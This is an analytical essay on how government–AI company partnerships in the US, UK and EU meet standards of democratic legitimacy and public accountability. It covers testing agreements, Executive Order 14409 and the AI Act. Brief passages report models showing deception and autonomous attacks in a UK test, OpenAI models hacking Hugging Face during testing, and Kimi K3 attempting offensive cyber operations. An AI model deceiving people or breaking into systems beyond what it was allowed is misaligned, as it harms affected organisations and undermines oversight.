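# State–industry partnership on advanced AI and democratic accountability

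## What do democratic legitimacy and public accountability require?

A state–industry partnership is a standing arrangement in which a government and one or more companies share information, decisions, money or ownership related to a technology. In artificial intelligence, such partnerships mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and governments now test, buy and sometimes restrict them. Supporters argue that partnership brings a powerful technology under the authority of elected governments. Critics argue that it combines state and corporate secrecy and puts the technology beyond public control. The dispute concerns democratic legitimacy and public accountability, two concepts from political theory.

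### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

Democratic legitimacy is a decision-maker's rightful claim to citizens' obedience. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) requires any legitimating argument to establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they conflict with a person's own preferences. On this view, someone who voted against a legitimate tax still has a duty to pay it.

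The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently, calling a regime legitimate when the people living under it believed in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. Weber wanted to explain stability, and belief does that better than self-interest or habit. But people can believe in a regime out of ignorance. A public might trust a secret AI programme because it knew nothing about it, and distrust a lawful and well-run one because of a rumour. In both cases, whether the programme counted as legitimate would depend on whether it was judged by Weber's definition or the normative one.

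The distinction is not entirely sharp. David Beetham argued against Weber that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of its subjects' beliefs, and a regime can fail that test without its subjects noticing. Writing on AI often follows Beetham but emphasizes belief. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), for instance, treats legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that its holders use it rightfully. Evidence of such a belief is relevant to whether an arrangement will last, but only indirectly to whether anyone ought to obey.

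Two philosophical accounts of legitimacy matter especially for a dangerous technology. Bernard Williams held that a state is legitimate only if it provides security and the conditions for cooperation and also justifies how it provides them. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Raz's test favours experts, because an agency that has examined a model probably knows more about its risks than a voter does, and the test does not require the agency to be elected.

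### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf uses Abraham Lincoln's phrases to sort arguments about democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy is government *by* the people, meaning that binding decisions should originate in the real preferences of those they bind. Output legitimacy is government *for* the people, meaning that decisions should serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. *Governing in Europe* (1999) applies this reasoning to European integration, which weakens national governments' capacity to solve problems and therefore their democratic legitimacy.

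The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI across all sectors, shows what input looks like. It went through the European Parliament after extensive public consultation, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls it the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world. (Rost still rates its legitimacy as strained, partly because standards bodies without that authorisation turn its norms into technical specifications.)

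The algorithms that rank posts on social media are an example of useful output governed by rules that no constituency chose. Abiri recounts that platforms widened access and made it easier to speak and organise, but publics still asked why a few firms should set the rules of visibility. Scharpf's notion of output also requires more than usefulness, since it includes protection against abuse through individual rights, independent courts, and elections in which voters can remove officeholders.

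In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy to input and output legitimacy. It concerns the quality of the process between input and output: whether it works, who answers for it, how much of it outsiders can see, and whom it includes.

The drafting of the AI Act's code of practice raises a question of throughput legitimacy. The Act contains only general provisions on general-purpose models and leaves the details to a voluntary code, as CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes. The European Commission presented the drafting as inclusive and transparent, with four working groups under independent chairs. But the Act gives participants unequal roles. The EU's AI Office may invite model providers to help draw up codes, while civil society and academia "may support the process", according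 to the passage quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* adds, from the same report, that smaller participants could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, count nearly 1,000 stakeholders in the process and object that a few leading American companies still got privileged access near its end. The campaign groups have a stake in the dispute, so their report needs some caution. Even so, the number of participants shows little about whether the process was fair if some of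 them could talk to the drafters and others could not.

Schmidt argues that throughput behaves differently from the other two. Strong output can partly offset weak input, and the reverse. A good process cannot rescue a bad policy or supply missing participation, whereas a corrupt or biased process damages trust in everything around it. On that view a scrupulous testing procedure for AI models would not make up for the lack of a mandate, while favouritism in the testing could discredit a regime that a parliament had voted for and that worked. (Her argument here is largely about what publics can be persuaded of, so it sits closer to Weber's sense of legitimacy than to the normative one.)

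### Accountability, step by step

Public accountability is a relation in which a power-holder must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Scharpf treats accountability to the electorate as one of the safeguards of output legitimacy, while Schmidt treats it as part of throughput legitimacy.

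In Bovens's definition of accountability, an actor, either an official or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a legislature, a court, an inspector, a professional association or the press. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but an actor that remains free to give any account it pleases has no such obligation. The forum must be able to question both the information the actor provides and the conduct itself, and it passes judgement. The actor may then face consequences, which range from fines and vetoes to a minister's resignation or an uncomfortable appearance on television.

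Scholars have disagreed about that final step, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks accountability differs from merely providing information because it includes the possibility of a sanction. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, which leads parliament to press the minister and the minister to press the agency.

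The definition excludes transparency, consultation and control alone, though each is often treated as accountability. Publishing a document does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. Consultation happens before a decision, while accountability concerns decisions already made. A government can also control a company by giving it orders without either of them explaining anything.

*Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2006), a longer version of the same work, explains what makes accountability *public*. The account must be open to citizens in principle, and it must concern the public domain, which includes private bodies when they exercise public privileges or receive public funding.

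From these definitions follow four questions to put to any arrangement:

1. **Who authorised it?** A statute is the clearest answer, a decision by a minister whom parliament can question a weaker one. Disclosure is no answer at all: *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that transparency about the principles governing an AI model does not amount to democratic authorisation of them.
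2. **Who learns what?** This covers the content of the information as well as the list of people who receive it.
3. **Who may question it?** The questioner needs the right to ask and enough knowledge to ask something useful.
4. **Who can impose consequences?** These may be legal, financial or electoral, and they must be possible, even if nobody ever uses them.

Partnerships make all four harder to answer because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Outsiders already struggle to work out who inside one large organisation contributed what to a decision. A partnership involves at least two organisations, and each can say the other was responsible.

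### From purchase to joint project

"Partnership" can mean several arrangements. The loosest is procurement, where a ministry buys access to a model much as it buys other software. In voluntary testing, a company lets a government evaluate a model, typically before its public release ("pre-deployment testing"), and the government shares what it finds. Under delegated self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces rules, with or without a public agency overseeing it. Scharpf notes that self-governing associations have little power of their own and otherwise act "in the shadow of the state", whose laws they need when members will not comply. Part ownership gives the state a financial interest in the company. In a joint project, state and company pool staff, money and facilities to build the technology.

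Compulsion can occur anywhere along this range. A joint project may be entirely voluntary, while a state at war can requisition a simple supply of goods. Cooperation becomes compulsion when the state penalises refusal with more than the loss of the deal on offer. A ministry is only bargaining if it drops a purchase because the seller rejects its terms, but threatening the seller's unrelated contracts is compulsion, even if the ministry never issues an order. Using threats or favours in this way, in place of legal orders, is informal pressure. A less clear case is a minister who tells companies to volunteer or face a new law. Whether this is compulsion probably depends on whether the legislature would really pass one.

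Legal compulsion can allow more accountability than informal pressure. A statute has identifiable authors and a court can review an order made under it, while a threat made by telephone may leave a court nothing to review.

### Dual use and the problem of timing

States take an interest in commercial AI partly because it is a dual-use technology, with civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* explains that EU export law applies the term to items, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The European Parliament's *List of dual-use items* (2021) adds items that may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair will find the same flaws for a thief. Export controls apply when somebody sells, ships or brokers an item abroad, so they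 would not stop a thief in the same country from using the model.

Control of a technology is also hard to time, a problem the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that a society can still change a technology while it is young, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this to people and institutions adjusting to the technology, and to obstruction by groups with an interest in keeping it in use.

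Collingridge's response to this dilemma was to recommend keeping several technical options open, favoring reversible decisions, and avoiding dependence on a few very large, capital-intensive units. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but mostly neglect these remedies.

Partnership can make the technology easier or harder to control. Testing before release produces knowledge while changes are still easy to make. But a state that buys heavily from a company, or owns part of it, joins the groups that want the technology to continue. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* observes that accountability basically takes place after the fact, which is when Collingridge expects control to be hardest. Bovens partly answers this problem by noting that actors who expect a forum's judgement often adjust their behaviour beforehand.

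### A confidential test

Suppose a company gives a government tester an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. The tester looks for dangerous abilities and reports to the company, which decides whether to release the model.

A legislature may have created the tester by statute, or a minister may have acted alone, as with the UK's AI Security Institute, which Rost notes has no founding legislation. Officials and company lawyers wrote the agreement, and the company decides whether to release the model. Voters have authorised the tester and the agreement only weakly, through the minister, and have not authorised the release.

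The tester learns what the model can do and the company learns what the tester found, but the information goes no further. If the existence of their agreement is confidential, a member of parliament may not know that a test took place. Rost found no mechanism in Britain requiring anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to give access.

The tester can ask the company's engineers why a safeguard failed, and the company can ask whether the tester used sound methods and guarded the model properly. A legislative committee could summon the tester's director, but it would have to know what to ask, and the director could cite the agreement to avoid answering.

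The tester and the company can each impose consequences on the other. The tester can write a damning report, alert ministers or end the arrangement, and the company can withhold its next model or sue if its secrets leak. Voters cannot punish either of them for conduct they never hear about.

This arrangement meets Bovens's definition of accountability in both directions, since each party must explain itself, can question and judge the other, and has something to lose. Bovens calls this mutual accountability when the bodies are on an equal footing, though the footing here may be less equal because the British institute can neither compel access nor block a release. It is not *public* accountability, because all of it happens in private, and neither party answers to citizens. The parties may still learn a great deal. Bovens assesses learning and popular control separately, and a confidential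 test could lead engineers to fix a serious flaw within days without giving voters more control over anyone.

The tester does answer to the public through a minister who answers to parliament, but this route gives parliament and the public only the information that the tester and the minister pass on. A defender of the company could argue that no firm owes the public an account of an unreleased product. This argument is fairly strong under Bovens's criterion, because a company that only lends a model for testing has taken no public money and exercises no public privilege. The duty to account to the public then falls on the tester, which spends public funds. It extends to the company once the company takes government money or gains authority to make rules for others.

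Actual institutions can be more accountable than this bare example. Rost rates the British institute's accountability as adequate because it publishes evaluation reports, releases its testing software openly and faces a parliamentary committee. Rost gives the top rating to the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices that use AI. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, holds its advisory proceedings in public and can order recalls, which the British institute cannot do. After approval, however, it relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems with their own devices. The ratings are Rost's judgements, but the powers behind them are matters of record.

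## How do governments and AI companies work together today?

The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a different arrangement for advanced AI. The United States combines testing agreements, military contracts and a presidential order. Britain has a government institute that depends on companies' cooperation, and the EU has a statute.

### Testing agreements in the United States

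The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. (By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the agreements and most of the reporting on them use CAISI.)

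OpenAI and Anthropic reached testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

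Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what the models are able to do. A commercial model normally refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing it doesn't show whether it could have helped. The versions CAISI receives can therefore be more dangerous than the ones companies sell. Developers' agreements with CAISI also provide for testing after release, joint research and work in classified settings.

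Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. A company that signs an agreement with a standards agency may therefore also be showing its model to security agencies.

The legal basis for this testing is an agreement that each company chooses whether to sign. NIST describes the changes that follow a test as "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement does not mention any power to demand a model or delay a release. The parties did not disclose the details of the agreements in May, according to the newsletter article *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

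CAISI publishes much less than it tests. Under its original name, it published a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart. In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while a new executive order took effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let publication resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

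CAISI still publishes some of its work, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the case when it reported in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). NIST lists new draft guidance on evaluation and assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released after the June instruction. But the recent evaluations that it lists by model name all concern Chinese models. One of them, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, put that model about eight months behind the frontier. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI can test them without an agreement or a duty of confidentiality. Its tests of American models before release depend on agreements with the companies, and the public mostly does not see the results.

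It has also become harder to tell who runs CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage it in about April 2026. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House and have them report to the same two men. A month later the Associated Press found that staff were reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Congress may struggle to oversee an informal reporting line because it leaves few documents to request and no obvious official to summon. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had ousted two of the center's leaders and that CAISI had removed documents about the testing agreements. He asked for the reasons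 by 1 September.

### Military contracts

The armed forces buy AI services under contract, and classification limits what either side can publish about secret work. OpenAI, for example, has a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships of this kind. A company can decline the terms, although the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it did.

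### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding exploitable flaws in software. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invokes the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but no specific statute. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to act.

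Section 3(a) of the order requires three officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They are the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA, which intercepts foreign communications) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency). Because the clause mentions only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but useful for making biological weapons would apparently not qualify. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, although CAISI was already testing models. The Journal reported that some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group.

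Section 3(a) of the order also covers designation, with the NSA's director making the "determination" after consulting other officials. The drafting is loose, because "determination" seems to refer to the threshold and not to the decision on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both, and the order gives neither job to anyone else. On this reading, the official who sets the standard also decides which models meet it, and no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the section does not mention Congress.

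Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government to decide whether a model under development counts as covered. The developer may have no other way to find out, because the benchmark is secret.

Under section 3(b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public release may come later. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December. The government could get it as early as 1 September, three months before the public. This access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements and protections for the company's intellectual property.

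Under section 3(b)(iii) of the order, developers and the government together choose which partners get early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of such infrastructure. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic had shared Mythos with 50 organisations by the spring, and that the White House had already opposed its plan to add another 70. The White House cited national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve the government as well. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, and a utility that was not chosen could not sue under it, because section 5(c) creates no enforceable rights.

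Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The disclaimer limits only how officials may read section 3, and section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

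### The order in practice

A White House official said in August that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House has not published it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) points out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The order requires secrecy about the benchmark, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, so withholding the framework is a choice.

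Officials went through the White House's AI model evaluation framework with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. Uninvited companies did not learn the rules, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

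The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. Officials told the companies that they would not test open-weight models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Open-source developers still have an interest in rules that might later extend to them, but most did not get a preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

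Little more has come out since. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

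Formally, any company can refuse to take part. (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the separate commitments that six companies made at the White House in September as only "morally binding".) The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank strongly critical of the administration, nonetheless calls the system de facto licensing. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI replaced a planned open launch with a limited preview at the government's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers the administration had approved could use the model. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", and it released the model broadly on 9 July.

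OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted just after seeing what happened to a rival. This is fairly good evidence that refusing looked likely to hurt the company. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which officials had not yet finished.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access, with no founding statute and no power to stop a release.

The institute differs from CAISI mainly in how much it publishes. For example, shortly before the White House briefing of 4 August, the institute released a test report warning that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks, according to 高.

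Outsiders can question a test as well as the models when the tester publishes its report, but not when a CAISI evaluation goes unpublished, even if CAISI ran the better test. However, a report published after a model's release comes too late to influence the company's decision to release it.

The institute also needs companies to give it access to their upcoming models, so it has some reason to avoid embarrassing them. Published reports alone cannot show whether it has ever held back for that reason.

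The two governments' testers sometimes work together. In a joint preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, they found that the model's guardrails did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to Khanna.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. Under Article 53, providers must document how they trained and tested a model and give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models.

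Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

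A company can calculate whether its model exceeds this threshold of 10^25 operations, and a critic can argue that the number is too high or too low. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a developer can make a model much more capable without using much more computing power. The American benchmark measures a dangerous ability directly, which is probably a better test in principle, but outsiders cannot check whether the NSA has set its threshold at a sensible level.

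Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a provider, evaluate its model and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these fines in the EU's Court of Justice. Under the Act's original timetable, the power to fine these providers began in August 2026. A company can decline to sign the voluntary code of practice that fills in the details of the Act, but it must then show that it complies another way. The Act does not require companies to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

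A statute can still leave a duty unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning particular setups that people can put to use, and treats a model as one component of a system. The duty to report serious incidents involving models therefore depends on a term that the Act never properly defines for them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, reportedly during testing. Whether a provider would have to report such a break-in could depend on whether the test setup counted as a "system".

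Citizens can read the statute's duties and the training summaries, but most of the documentation goes only to officials, who must protect trade secrets.

### The three systems compared

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who authorised it?** | Companies and CAISI, by agreement; the president, by an order that names no particular statute as its source | Ministers, without a founding statute; companies consent to each test | The European Parliament and member governments, by statute |
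| **Who learns what?** | Agencies see models, often with reduced safeguards. Participating companies see the framework. The public sees few results on American models. | The institute sees the models that companies lend it. The public sees the findings it chooses to publish. | The AI Office receives notifications and incident reports, and documentation on request. The public sees the duties and training summaries. |
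| **Who may question it?** | Congress, and courts in information lawsuits, though the administration has withheld key documents | A parliamentary committee, and outside experts who read the published reports | The Commission questions companies; the European Parliament questions the Commission |
| **Who can impose consequences?** | Nobody, under the agreements or the order. Agencies can use other powers, such as export controls, and Congress can legislate. | Ministers and Parliament, over the institute. Nobody can penalise a company for refusing a test. | The Commission, through fines, restrictions and withdrawal, subject to review in court |

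## Why might partnership protect democratic institutions?

American and British officials can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. Supporters of partnership want governments and AI companies to work together far more closely than that, and they think this would protect democracy as well as national security. Put as strongly as possible, their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

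1. Advanced AI confers power of a kind that states normally hold.
2. The executives who control it are unelected.
3. Elected governments answer to courts, legislatures and voters.
4. A government cannot govern what it cannot inspect.
5. Companies alone cannot protect their models from hostile states.
6. Democracies should therefore bring the technology under public authority by cooperating with the companies that build it.

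### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The recent form of this argument owes most to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who self-published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) into an arrangement like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on it. He says his main claim is about what will happen, whether anyone likes it or not, but he also argues that no other option is sane.

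*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the forecasts against events up to May 2026. Most of those about technology and energy had held up or were on course, but most of those about politics were off course. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The government had become a customer instead. For example, Anthropic signed a $200 million defence contract, and its model Claude was the first that the government authorised for classified networks.

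The following month brought Executive Order 14409 and the export controls on two Anthropic models. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but so far the president and the security agencies have driven the government's involvement, without the large role for Congress that he expected. (He also has money riding on his forecasts, because he went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund.)

### Power on the scale of a state

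Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and thinks it could allow a chief executive to overthrow the US government. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a danger that does not require a coup. It borrows Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives only while state and society balance each other. A state that is too weak cannot keep order or protect rights, and one that is too strong suppresses its citizens.

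Artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision) could upset this balance in either direction. If it spreads faster among private actors than within government, the state could become too weak, even if nobody seizes power. It would get worse at its job relative to everyone else, and people would have less reason to accept its authority.

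*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, instead describes AI as "intelligence on tap". Thousands of businesses would combine it with their own equipment and knowledge to make different products, and governments could keep their military secrets without controlling the whole industry. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects that every major technological revolution has eventually produced calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs.

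Past false alarms are a reason to doubt the next one, but they cannot settle whether AI is an exception, as nuclear weapons were. AI already provides at least one state-like power. OpenAI's models broke into another company in July, and governments normally reserve such operations for their own agencies and prosecute anyone else who tries them. The premise is therefore true of hacking today, but it is still a forecast for military or economic dominance. Even if the forecast is right, a government might control the most dangerous uses of AI without taking part in the rest of the business.

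### Unelected executives

Around the start of March 2026, after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing its terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked on X whether an elected government or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI, as David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute recounts in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. Altman said company leaders should help the elected government but not have as much power as it does, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. This view also suited OpenAI, which had just signed its own defence contract. Altman added that it might be better if building AGI were a government project.

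The heads of banks and drug companies are unelected, like the heads of AI companies, but few people consider their ordinary decisions illegitimate. Competition, courts and regulators constrain what banks and drug companies can do. Wroe doubts that competition will constrain AI companies for long, because AI that writes good code may help build its successor, which could turn one company's small lead into one that rivals cannot overcome.

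The companies' internal checks have a poor record too. Aschenbrenner writes that their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", which Dubach reads as referring to OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and within five days the board had reinstated him and changed its membership. The employees constrained the board, but they are no more accountable to the public than Altman is.

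An unelected executive can still be right to refuse an elected government. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). If the government read the Constitution differently, whether his refusal protected citizens or obstructed their elected officials would depend on whose reading was correct. Being unelected is a much stronger objection to executives who set rules for everyone else than to one who declines to do work for the government.

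### Which government?

Wroe argues that a state exists to serve all its people and that a democratic state answers to them, which gives it a legitimacy that a company cannot have. Aschenbrenner makes a more conservative case for the same premise. He writes that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but that long-standing courts, laws, checks and balances, and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent this. He would rather rely on those institutions than on something a start-up invented a few years ago.

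Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* puts the difficulty in its headline. In the American case, "government" has mostly meant the executive branch. Courts, legislatures and voters help hold the American government accountable, but they have little part in its dealings with AI companies. Executive Order 14409, for example, gives Congress no role in testing frontier models. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the important decisions in private meetings, without a legislative choice or a public vote.

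People who make this argument differ in how much attention they give the legislature. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved, partly because only Congress can supply the money. In a footnote, he notes that neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who proposes an allied AI project, lists congressional and judicial oversight among the remedies for secrecy.

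*The Technological Republic* (2025) offers much less on this point. Karp and Zamiska, Palantir's chief executive and his long-time deputy, argue that the software industry must take on the West's most urgent problems, including the AI arms race, to preserve Western freedoms. They want more technology companies to use their power and money in the national interest, as UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) explains. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that it included Silicon Valley's moral duty to help the country defend itself. Palantir has a commercial interest in this duty because it sells software to governments. Priou objects that the book says very little about republicanism, or how the people should organise themselves, and much more about how technologists should. A company could completely fulfil its duty to the state even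 if the public had no control over either.

A defender of the current American approach could reply that the president is elected too, and that Congress can hold hearings, change the law or withhold money when it dislikes the result. This is true, and it gives a partnership run by the president more democratic authority than a company's chief executive has alone. But Congress has to know what an arrangement involves before it can object. Voters judge a president only once every four years, on everything at once, and cannot vote against one who has already served two terms. The premise therefore gives good support to a partnership that a legislature has authorised and can inspect, but rather weak support to one that the executive runs alone.

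### Inspection, and what voters can see

Governments can only regulate what they can measure, as Bullock and colleagues put it, following the political scientist James C. Scott. This is why states keep registers of births and require companies to file accounts. But people often learn what an AI model can do only after its training, or even after its release (Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that a strategy from the research institute RAND recommends better tools for understanding frontier AI, visibility into the computing power behind it, and more expertise in regulation (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*).

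These are all arguments for access, which a government can get without a partnership. Health inspectors have a legal right to enter restaurant kitchens, and the European Commission has the power to evaluate a model under the AI Act. Belfield also proposes that companies be legally required to notify the government before a frontier training run, allow audits of their data centres and, in time, seek approval before releasing risky models.

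An inspector with a right of entry still depends on the company's engineers, who know the model best. A company that cooperates grudgingly can answer every question while volunteering nothing. Good inspection probably needs both legal power and some goodwill, and companies may show more goodwill when they know inspectors have that power.

States can also extend inspection beyond companies. Bullock and colleagues warn that AGI would make monitoring so cheap that a state could punish every minor offence. They give the example of Tesla, which recalled its self-driving software in 2022 because it let cars roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers regularly do at empty junctions.

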